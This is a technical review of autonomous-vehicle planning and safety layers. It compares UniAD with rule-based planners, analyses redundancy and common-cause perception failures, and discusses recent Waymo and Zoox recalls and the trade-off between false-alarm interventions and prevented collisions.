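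The textbook planner fails to avoid a car that steers at the vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts do not anticipate the turn and the planner avoids a place where the other car will not be. In the runs where the textbook planner did worst compared with UniAD's own planner, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's estimate of the drivable area often missed the road the vehicle was supposed to take.

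The textbook planner's gain does not seem to come mainly from driving slowly. Both planners start at 1 m/s, and after one second UniAD's has reached 3.5 m/s and the textbook planner 2.2 m/s. But when Look grouped the scenarios by speed difference, the gain was 14.6 points where the planners differed by less than 0.5 m/s over the first four seconds, and 4.0 points where the textbook planner was more than 1.5 m/s slower. Caution does matter for the other fourteen textbook planners, which collided less often per step than UniAD's planner but also covered less of the route.

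### What the 182 crashes show

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. Look sorts these by what the best textbook planner did in the same scenario:

| Textbook planner in the same scenario | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the route | 31 | 17% |
| Also hit a car | 131 | 72% |
| Neither | 20 | 11% |

Look attributes the first 31 crashes to UniAD's planner because another planner avoided crashing with the same perception network. This is a reasonable reading, but once the planners chose different actions, the network received different images because the cameras were in different places. A slower car also gives the network more frames in which to detect an obstacle. In a few of the 31 runs, UniAD's planner may have driven the car into a position from which its perception failed.

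The 131 shared crashes cannot be attributed to perception. The network may have missed the car or forecast its motion wrongly, but both planners may also have chosen badly, or the attacking car may have made a crash unavoidable. Look acknowledges that its experiment cannot separate these causes. A third planner might have avoided some of the 131, so 17% is not an upper limit on the share of crashes that better planning could prevent. NeuroNCAP's high detection rates suggest that planning was at fault in more of the crashes, though it is a different simulator with different scenarios.

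In the last 20 runs, the textbook planner hit no car but also did not finish. It may have left the route, hit something else or run out of time, so these runs are weak evidence about the cause of UniAD's crash. Look does not report how many times the textbook planner hit a car where UniAD's planner finished. UniAD crashed in about two thirds of the scenarios, or roughly 290, so the 182 runs leave out more than 100 of its crashes, which must have involved something other than a car, such as a fence or a building.

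### How far the result carries

UniAD dates from 2023, and its planner is easier to beat than a current one. *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score on the same scenarios for a newer model that learns to predict future video features and its own trajectory together.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | UniAD's planner | Hybrid A\* with optimizer | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
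| Easy | 80 | 63.2 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| Medium | 157 | 33.5 | 48.3 | 55.6 |
| Hard | 96 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Extreme | 103 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Average of the four | | 32.0 | 41.8 | 44.9 |

WA-JEPA is better overall but worse in the hard scenarios. It replaces the perception as well as the planner, so its overall lead does not show that its planner is better. A conventional planner with equally good perception might score even higher. That comparison cannot be run directly, because WA-JEPA's planner uses learned features rather than a list of objects that a conventional planner could read.

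Newer models do not always outscore hybrid A\* with the optimizer, either. When each of the 436 scenarios counts equally, *Latent-WAM++* (2026), another model of this kind, scores 30.1, compared with about 41 for hybrid A\* with the optimizer and 44.6 for WA-JEPA. Higher scores than WA-JEPA's, up to 54.7, have been published for some models, but on other versions of the simulator or other sets of scenarios. UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across those versions.

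The scenarios have more serious limits. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so the results don't show how either planner treats pedestrians or cyclists. Many scenarios are variants of the same scene, so the true uncertainty is larger than the standard errors. The score also ignores driving direction, so a planner can use the oncoming lane without losing points, which helps one whose main strength is driving around stationary cars. On nuPlan, which penalizes driving in the oncoming lane, hybrid A\* with the optimizer scored 81.6 in ordinary scenarios, while the lattice on the route's centreline scored 90.0.

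There is some evidence from other end-to-end models. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the learned planner and passed its trajectory to a conventional optimizer, which tried several alternatives and rejected any that came too close to a predicted road user. On 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, this raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 55.9 and reduced collisions from 117 to 97. Scores also rose for UniAD and a newer model, DriveTransformer, but each was tested on only 11 routes, and DriveTransformer completed less of its routes. The system also adds a forward radar, so perception was not quite the same. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the layer that uses the radar lowered the driving score by only two points but raised collisions from 10 to 16.

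Much of VAD's improvement may have come from getting a stalled car to move. Removing the term that rewards progress lowered the score on the 36 routes from 63.6 to 53.1 but also reduced collisions from 10 to 2, so a higher driving score does not always mean fewer crashes.

### Planners that combine learning with rules

On nuPlan, where perception is perfect, some of the best planners now combine learned and conventional planning. Diffusion Planner, for instance, generates trajectories with a network and can then use rules to refine them and choose among them. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a rule-based planner, and LAD, a small language model that plans. The table gives closed-loop scores with traffic that reacts to the car. The hard set consists of scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly, which puts it at a disadvantage there.

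| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice on the route | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| RAD | Rules | – | 80.5 |
| Diffusion Planner alone | Learned by imitation | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| LAD | Learned by imitation | – | 70.8 |
| CaRL | Learned from rewards | 90.6 | – |
| PLUTO | Learned, with rules | 89.7 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

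Adding rules to Diffusion Planner raised its score by 10 points in ordinary scenarios and 13 in hard ones. Adding learning to good rules has gained much less. On interPlan, the rule-based RAD scored 72, the learned LAD 40 and the two combined 74. The benchmark has only 80 scenarios, so the two-point gain amounts to less than the score for two of them.

RAD beats PDM-Closed's score of 42 on interPlan mainly because it searches for new paths at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic, and relaxes some road rules when the way is blocked. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many "hard" scenarios only require a lane change. RAD still uses human driving data, since its proposals include typical manoeuvres extracted from recordings.

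A planner could also improve through better forecasts of what others will do. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* by giving planners the true future motion of other road users. In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed improved only from 92.8 to 93.8. DTPP, a learned planner, fell from 37 to 25 on interPlan. Forecasts still matter, because without any, PDM-Closed dropped to 41 in the same replayed traffic.

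Better proposals helped far more. Raising the number of PDM-Closed's proposals from 15 to 60 left its interPlan score at about 43, since all of them followed the same lane. Including proposals for the other lanes along the route raised the score to 63.7 with 60 proposals, but lowered the score in ordinary scenarios by about one point. Most networks were poor sources of proposals. With the same scoring rule choosing among 15 trajectories from each network, Diffusion Planner scored 26 on interPlan and GameFormer scored 4. The exception was a learned method that started its search from PDM-Closed's proposals and scored 57.

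These results fit Look's gains with standing cars, where the path search finds a way around the obstacle. They are also consistent with the failures against attacking cars, which come from bad forecasts. Most simulated vehicles in nuPlan follow their lanes, so assuming constant speed and direction is usually close enough, but it is badly wrong for a car that suddenly turns towards the autonomous vehicle. Distelzweig and colleagues show only that perfect forecasts add little in fairly predictable traffic.

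### An experiment that would settle the question

Look's swap changes two things at once. UniAD's planner is a network trained by imitation that uses internal features, while the textbook planners are written code that uses a list of objects and a road outline. A better experiment would take several current end-to-end models that output objects, keep their perception fixed, and compare four planners on each:

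1. the model's own planner
2. a learned planner that receives only the objects and the road outline
3. a conventional planner that receives the same
4. a learned planner whose proposals a conventional planner checks and selects.

Comparing the first two would show how much the internal features help, if both networks have the same training. Comparing the second and third would show whether learning helps when both have the same information. The learned planners should train in closed loop, because CaRL's results suggest that some of their weakness on nuPlan comes from imitation rather than from learning itself. The teams would have to fix all settings before the test, using separate scenes.

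Every planner should also drive each scenario twice, once using the network's perception and once using the simulator's true objects. If the planner crashes only when using the network's perception, perception is the likely cause. If it crashes both times, either the planner failed or the crash was unavoidable, and a search through all physically possible manoeuvres could separate those two cases. These tests would sort by cause the 131 shared crashes that Look could not explain.

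The scenarios would need pedestrians, ordinary city speeds, traffic that reacts, and a penalty for driving on the wrong side. There would also need to be more of them, because the gain with crossing cars was 15 points with a standard error of 8, and halving that error takes about four times as many independent scenarios. If a conventional planner still outperformed a network trained in closed loop on the same objects, the case for hand-written planning would be much stronger. If its lead disappeared, Look's result would mainly be evidence against planning by imitation.

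## Can a safety layer catch what perception has missed?

Look replaced UniAD's planner with a textbook planner, and the two planners hit a car in many of the same scenarios. Both relied on the same perception network, so neither could have avoided a car that the network had missed. A safety layer has the same problem if it uses the same list of detected objects.

Suppose the detector misses the van stopped 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The object list is empty, so the planner holds its speed. A Simplex switch would brake 20.8 m from the nearest obstacle, but none is listed, so the car continues. RSS has no vehicle ahead to keep a distance from, and a control barrier function has no safety margin to enforce. Each calculation would be correct if the road were empty, but the car hits the van at full speed after four seconds.

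This is a common-cause failure, because one missed detection causes both the planner and the check on it to fail. Such a checker is still useful when the planner is at fault, as the braking rule in the NeuroNCAP tests showed. But to catch a van missing from the list, the safety layer needs information that the planner did not have.

### Other sensors, other software or a simpler test

Separate sensors help most when the measurement is bad. Low sun may blind a camera but has no effect on radar. Sensors on the same roof still share a viewpoint, so a parked lorry that hides a van from the cameras usually hides it from the lidar as well. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its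 view of the officer. Another sensor in the same place might have lost sight of the officer too, so the car would have needed to remember the instruction.

Separate algorithms cost less than separate sensors, because two programs can read the same sensor. Two networks with different designs may make different mistakes. But if both were trained on the same recordings, and nobody labelled an overturned lorry in them, both may fail to detect one. The programs may also share a calibration, a clock or a position estimate. If a lidar is misaligned by two degrees, every program that uses it will place a van 60 m away 2.1 m to the side of its true position, roughly in the next lane.

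The third remedy is raw geometry, such as the unclassified lidar points above the ground that Autoware's perception reports alongside its object list. Suppose a lidar sends out pulses 0.2° apart both horizontally and vertically. An object with a visible area A at distance d then returns about

N = A / (0.0035d)²

points per scan. The back of the van, at 4 m², returns about 90 points from 60 m away, which is hard to miss even if the van carries an unusual load that confuses the detector. A tyre lying in the road, with an area of 0.12 m², returns only three. If the checker ignores groups of fewer than ten points to avoid reacting to noise, it will detect the tyre at about 31 m. That is early enough at 15 m/s. At 30 m/s a car needs 75 m to stop, and from there the tyre returns fewer than two points.

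A geometric checker can also make errors. Steam from a drain can return points, so the checker may brake unnecessarily. It also has to locate the ground, which the Autonomous Land Vehicle's obstacle detector did poorly on open terrain.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

If two systems disagree about whether there is a van ahead, the car cannot tell which is right. It could brake whenever either system reports a van, but then it would brake for the false alarms of both. With three systems, it can follow the majority. The table assumes that each system misses one obstacle in 1,000, raises a false alarm on one clear road in 1,000, and makes its errors independently of the others.

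| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Misses per million obstacles | False interventions per million clear roads |
|---|---|---|
| Any one system | 0.001 | 2,997 |
| At least two | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 2,997 | 0.001 |

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, but many driving decisions have more than two possible answers. Three systems may draw the lane in three different places, leaving no majority. Averaging their answers can fail at a fork, just as averaging two paths around the van does.

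*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's slides from a 2024 Mobileye presentation, extends the vote to such decisions with Primary–Guardian–Fallback fusion. The Primary and the Fallback each produce an answer, such as the shape of the lane or a complete trajectory. The Guardian (unrelated to Apollo's module of the same name) only checks whether the Primary's answer is valid. The car uses the Primary's answer if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's otherwise.

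Let each of the three be wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The car ends up with a wrong answer in these cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it by mistake, and the Fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

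The combined error rate is 3ε² − 2ε³, which is of order ε² because every case needs at least two errors. A majority vote among three systems gives the same formula, and for yes-or-no questions the two methods make the same decisions. Mobileye illustrates this with a camera as the Primary, radar as the Guardian and lidar as the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree about braking, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the lidar decides, and its answer must match one of theirs.

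If the Guardian reads the Primary's object list, it accepts the Primary's mistake whenever the Primary misses the van, and the combined error rate rises from about 3ε² back to about ε. The car then does not use the Fallback's output, even if the Fallback detected the van.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also give a reason for training a separate system on each sensor instead of one large network on all of them. In their artificial example, radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard, and each is wrong with probability ε. A network that has learned to use the radar and lidar is already right in all but about ε of the cases. The camera can improve its answer mainly when the other two disagree, which happens in about 2ε of the examples, so the network learns little from the camera during training. They prove that the resulting delay is 1/ε times the time needed to learn from the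 camera alone, or a thousand times for ε = 0.001. Training the systems separately and then taking a vote reaches an error of order ε² without this delay. Because the example is contrived and assumes independent errors, it does not predict how much a real fused network loses.

Mobileye had already argued for separation in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), which describes plans for two completely separate self-driving systems. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) states that sensors with overlapping fields of view are redundant, but are independent only if each subsystem can do the job alone.

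### One shared cause can outweigh the rest

With ε = 0.001, a single system is wrong 1,000 times in a million. Majority voting or Mobileye's fusion reduces this to about 3 in a million if the errors are independent.

Suppose that 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables all three systems at once. Such failures occur 10 times in a million (0.01 × 0.001). Voting removes none of them, so they make up about three quarters of the failures that remain.

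| Share of failures with a common cause | Independent part, per million | Shared part, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 10 | 13 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 100 | 102 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A patch of smoke that blinds all three systems would be enough to produce a 1% share, even if the car met one only once in every 100,000 situations.

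Shared causes matter more as the systems get better, because the independent part shrinks with the square of ε and the shared part only in proportion to ε. If engineers make each system ten times more reliable and the common share stays at 1%, the total falls from 13 to about 1 in a million. With fully independent errors, it would have fallen from 3 to 0.03 in a million. At that point, finding one more shared cause may help more than improving any single detector.

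Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, show why engineers are tempted to assume independence. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a worked example with invented numbers, a camera, a lidar and a radar each face 1,000 pedestrians, and the three sensors miss none, one and two of them. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails with probability

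p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same estimate, so the calculation reduces the data needed by 99%.

The reduction in test data depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If 1% of the average sensor's failures were shared, they alone would cause about 20 misses per million, nearly twice the calculated total. A sample of 1,000 pedestrians would almost certainly contain no shared misses. To show with 95% confidence that shared misses are rarer than 11 per million, engineers would need about 270,000 encounters without one, which is more data than the calculation avoided. Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors work on different physical principles, but they do so only for a "first analysis", and their framework includes a later step for dependent performance.

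### How often do real failures coincide?

There is little public evidence on whether a safety layer can catch what perception has missed. An ideal study would report how often lidar misses an object that the cameras have also missed. Outsiders have mostly indirect evidence, and the clearest pattern in it is that a driving system tends to repeat its own mistakes.

Repeated scans also provide redundancy. A car travelling at 15 m/s scans the van about 26 times between 60 m away and 20.8 m away, where a Simplex switch must act. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of missing the van in each scan, it would miss it in all 26 about once in 67 million approaches. Real detectors would miss it in all 26 far more often, because whatever made the van hard to recognize in one scan is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

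A larger-scale example is Waymo's fleet, whose cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times in the 37 days up to 6 November 2026. If such entries were independent, three would happen on the same day about once every two years at that rate. Three happened on 9 November, because cars running the same software met the same closure and made the same mistake.

This is evidence of dependence between copies of one system, but it does not measure the dependence between a camera system and a lidar system in the same car, which is the quantity used in Mobileye's theorem. Still, the evidence makes it risky to assume that perception errors are independent. It also suggests that engineers should look for shared failures in particular scenes, since an average over all driving would dilute them.

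### Zoox's collision checker

In its 2026 safety framework, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes an additional layer of collision checking. This layer uses "its own perception and algorithms" to determine whether each planned trajectory is safe or whether it should intervene.

This is the right structure for the missing van. If the main detector overlooks the van, the planner still proposes to drive on, but the checker has a separate chance to detect it and veto the trajectory. How likely the checker is to succeed depends on details that the framework leaves out, such as which sensors it reads and whether it is learned. "Its own perception" could mean separate sensors or separate software reading the same ones, and only separate sensors would protect against a dirty lens.

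The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) calls the checker "genuinely unusual" and notes that Zoox recalled all its robotaxis about three weeks before publishing the framework. Such a recall is usually a software update, since the company owns the cars.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an incident in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had cordoned off with cones. A Zoox vehicle with no passengers drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote operator. Nobody was hurt. Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", recalled 105 vehicles, and released an update on 15 July. It found no other similar events.

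The filing does not mention the collision checker. The checker may have missed the smoke along with the main system, or it may have caused the hard braking that ended the incident. It may also have had no reason to intervene until the car was inside the smoke. One incident is not enough to tell which of these happened.

Smoke is a difficult test for any such design because it can affect several sensors at once. It blocks a camera's view and scatters lidar pulses, while radar mostly passes through. A checker that uses lidar geometry also needs a rule for handling the points that smoke returns. If it treats them as solid, the car will brake for the exhaust of a cold lorry, but filtering them out might also remove a fire engine behind the smoke from the map.

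The checker can require a measurement showing that the road ahead is empty, instead of looking for obstacles. It then limits the car to a speed from which it can stop within the stretch confirmed empty. If smoke leaves only 15 m of confirmed road, a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² may travel at no more than 10.7 m/s. The checker doesn't need to recognize smoke, but it must distinguish "nothing there" from "no measurement". This rule would have slowed a car entering the fire scene, making a collision less likely, but it would not have made the car stay out of the firefighters' way.

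### Waymo and the empty lane

Even with perfect sensors, a collision checker can let a car enter a closed lane. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s beside a line of cones 40 m apart and moves sideways at 1.5 m/s. Its 2 m width takes 1.3 s to cross the line, and the car travels 33 m in that time, so it fits between two cones without touching either. If the next 200 m of the closed lane are empty, the car also has far more than the 52 m it needs to stop at 6 m/s², and the checker would correctly find no collision.

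Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026. The spring events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn events come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
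| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
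| 6 November | Waymo releases an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Besides the Burlingame closure, it cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed all traffic on Interstate 280. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it. Here too the space was physically free, but driving into it was hazardous because the police were slowing traffic.

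Waymo then also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Test drives continue with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the November recall, and for now its cars stay off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

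An unrecognized closure can be dangerous even when no collision results, because it lets the car into the wrong lane and leaves the safety layer calculating with assumptions that no longer hold. On an open freeway, the safety layer can reasonably assume that nobody will step out from behind a parked machine, but in a closure, construction workers may do so. With the earlier figures for a hidden pedestrian who walks out 2 m from the car's path, the car could travel at no more than 7.3 m/s, less than a third of the 25 m/s in this example.

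Whether a second perception system would have kept the cars out depends on why they drove in. The report on the first recall gives two possible causes, either or both of which may have applied. The cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A second perception system could help with a failure of recognition. If the problem was priority, the car may have detected the cones and needed a better rule for choosing between a closed lane and whatever else it was avoiding. The June update addressed both causes, and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. The November description of the defect, as Wilkins quotes it, again covers both recognition and avoidance.

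A May 2026 recall over flooded roads is a clearer case of a car detecting a hazard but handling it badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. More sensors would not have made the car stop, because it had already detected the hazard.

Waymo says its onboard validation layer includes checks against traffic law, which should cover a closed lane. The report on the first construction-zone recall does not mention the layer. The layer may have lacked data on the closure, or it may have rated entering the lane as the less dangerous option. The published facts are consistent with either explanation.

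A safety layer can do better if the closure is converted into geometry. Software could join neighbouring cones with an imaginary wall, and an ordinary collision check would reject any path that crosses it. The software would still have to detect the cones and distinguish a line that closes a lane from one that guides traffic across it. Road agencies' lists of planned closures are a more independent source, because smoke, glare and a badly trained detector don't affect them. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better. However, a list of planned closures won't include a rolling police roadblock, and it may be out of date if a crew starts early.

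### Data that would answer the question

The most useful number would be the probability that the safety layer misses an object, given that the main system has missed it. A company could measure this by replaying recorded drives through both systems and finding the objects each one missed. Later frames often reveal what was there, since a van that was unclear at 60 m is obvious at 10 m. To show with 95% confidence that the layer shares fewer than 1% of the main system's misses, the company would need about 300 objects that the main system missed and the layer caught, with no shared misses. If the main system misses one relevant object in 1,000, collecting that many would take about 300,000 encounters with relevant objects, which a large fleet could record.

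*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* proposes treating a sensing failure as relevant only if it could lead to a safety incident, which would exclude a failure to detect an object a mile away. A failure to detect the van would count if it lasted until the car could no longer stop in time.

The company should report results separately for darkness, rain, smoke, blocked views and unusual objects, because an average share of 1% could mean 0.1% in clear weather and nearly 100% in smoke. It should also report false interventions on the same recordings, since a layer could miss very little simply by braking constantly.

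Engineers can use staged tests to check whether the safety layer depends on the main system's object list. They could delete a van from the list, leave the raw sensor data untouched, and measure whether the safety layer still stops the car in time. If it doesn't, the layer depends on the list. Passing would show that the layer has a separate source of information, but not that its errors in ordinary driving are independent of the main system's.

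A short log would settle most of what is now guesswork about the Zoox and Waymo incidents. It would show what each perception system detected at each moment, whether the safety layer flagged a problem, and how the car responded. Waymo would also need to publish how many lane closures its cars passed correctly, because eight entries into closed lanes in 37 days could be a rare failure among thousands of closures or a frequent one among a few dozen.

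## When does an override prevent harm, and when does it cause it?

A safety layer that detects the van still has to respond to it correctly. Overrides prevent a large share of collisions in simulation, but on the road another driver may hit a car that brakes unnecessarily, and a fallback can injure someone. Investigators have documented one fatal crash in which the software delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and another crash in which a car pulled over with a person trapped underneath.

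### Collisions prevented in simulation

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of human driving and added a hand-written fallback layer. The layer checks whether the car can physically follow each planned trajectory, whether the trajectory breaks a traffic rule, and whether it comes too close to the predicted position of any other object. If a check fails, the layer generates simple alternatives along the lane, such as holding speed, keeping a distance or stopping hard. It discards those that fail the same checks, and the car follows the remaining one closest to the original plan.

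| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the recorded human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Uncomfortable braking became rarer because the layer also rejects jerky trajectories, so an override need not mean an emergency stop. However, the layer also made the car drive more slowly. One collision every 217 miles is still far too many for a driverless car, although passing within 5 cm of an object or the road's edge counts as a collision here. In one failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

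Vitelli and colleagues also drove the system for more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control 7.9% of the time. They conclude that the layer is necessary, but they do not report how many of its interventions were necessary.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) rejects unsafe trajectories in one step and chooses among the safe ones in another. It runs the rule-based planner PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive\*, a neural planner with hand-written post-processing. A verifier discards any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds if other road users kept their speed and direction. A scoring formula then picks the better of the remaining trajectories. If none remains, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

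They tested several arrangements on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with traffic that reacts to the car.

| Arrangement | At-fault collisions | Driving score | Time steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 92.2 | 0.16% |
| FlowDrive\* with its own check | 25 | 93.0 | 0.29% |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.8 | – |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier | 17 | 92.4 | 0.14% |
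| FlowDrive\* with Mosaic's verifier | 15 | 93.4 | 0.31% |
| Both planners with Mosaic's verifier | 16 | 94.2 | 0.12% |

Replacing each planner's own weak check with a strict one reduced collisions from 25 to 16. The weak checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². With no check, the two planners together had 40 collisions. Choosing between the two planners improved the driving score but prevented no further collisions.

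Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. Ten were unavoidable for any planner, because the simulation either started the car in a crash or just before one, or replayed faulty detections as real objects. Two were another driver's fault, and four came from poor forecasts and noisy perception. If each planner also had the ten unavoidable collisions without the check, the stricter check reduced the rest from 15 to 6.

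A second planner can also prevent an emergency stop. At least one proposal failed verification in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%. PDM-Closed alone needed emergency braking in 0.14% of steps, so the reduction was small.

An override can also act on the pedals and steering instead of the trajectory. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached a set of written rules to TransFuser v6, a trained driving network, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the current speed. Each sets a limit on the steering command s or on the pedal command u, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). If the network proposes u₀ and s₀, the guard solves

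minimize ½[(u − u₀)² + (s − s₀)²], subject to the limits.

Like a control barrier function, the guard changes the command as little as possible. Suppose a red light's stop line is 18 m ahead and the guard's limit is calculated for braking of 4 m/s². The highest speed from which the car can stop in time is √(2 × 4 × 18) = 12 m/s. If the car is travelling at 14 m/s and engineers have chosen to divide speed errors by 5 m/s, the upper limit on u is (12 − 14)/5 = −0.4. If the network outputs light throttle, u₀ = 0.3, the guard replaces it with 40% braking and leaves the steering unchanged.

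The team tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 simulated hazards, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar version. With the guard, the share of routes completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3% in the unfamiliar versions and fell from 93.3% to 92.3% in the familiar ones. Some of these differences may be chance, because the figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard rather than the team's own runs.

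| Share of routes with | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The share of routes that ran out of time also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, whose scenarios are familiar to the network, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed. The guard improves results where the network drives badly but worsens them where it already drives well.

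These simulations are better at measuring the harm an override prevents than the harm it causes. In the SafetyNet tests, the simulated drivers behind the car always tried to brake in time. Mosaic's count of at-fault collisions leaves out those in which another driver runs into the back of the test car.

### How many false alarms are too many?

A check that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the car intervenes needlessly 0.36 times an hour, or about once every three hours. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have 3,600 needless interventions a day. Reducing needless interventions to one per 10,000 hours of driving would require a false-alarm rate of one in 360 million checks.

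Suppose the driving software makes a mistake that only the safety layer can correct once in 10,000 hours. At 0.36 false alarms an hour, the layer intervenes needlessly 3,600 times for each of these mistakes. If one needless intervention in 1,000 leads to a collision, the layer causes 3.6 collisions for every one it prevents, even if it catches every mistake. It can still reduce injuries if the collisions it prevents are much worse. In general, the layer does more good than harm if

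m × c × S₁ > f × q × S₂

where m is the rate of dangerous mistakes, c the share the layer catches, f the rate of false interventions and q the chance that one of them causes a collision. S₁ and S₂ are the average harm from a collision prevented and from one caused. In this example, S₁ has to be more than 3.6 times S₂.

Engineers can trade one error for the other by changing how certain the layer must be before it brakes. If the probability of a real hazard is p, braking is the better choice when

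p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_crash)

where C_brake is the expected harm from braking needlessly and C_crash the harm from ignoring a real hazard. With an empty road behind the car, C_crash might be 1,000 times C_brake, and the layer should brake at a probability of 0.1%. If a lorry is following closely, the ratio might fall to 20, which raises the threshold to about 5%. A fixed threshold will therefore be too timid in some traffic and too aggressive in other traffic.

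### Being hit from behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, one second apart, so the gap is 15 m. A false alarm makes the front car brake at 8 m/s², the rate Mosaic uses for emergencies, and it stops in 14 m. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs 41 m to stop but has only 29 m, the gap plus the front car's stopping distance, and hits the front car at about 12 m/s.

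The collision does not happen if the layer cancels the alarm after half a second. By then the front car has slowed only to 11 m/s, and if it holds that speed, the follower stays more than 8 m behind. The follower also stays that far behind if the front car brakes to a stop at 3 m/s².

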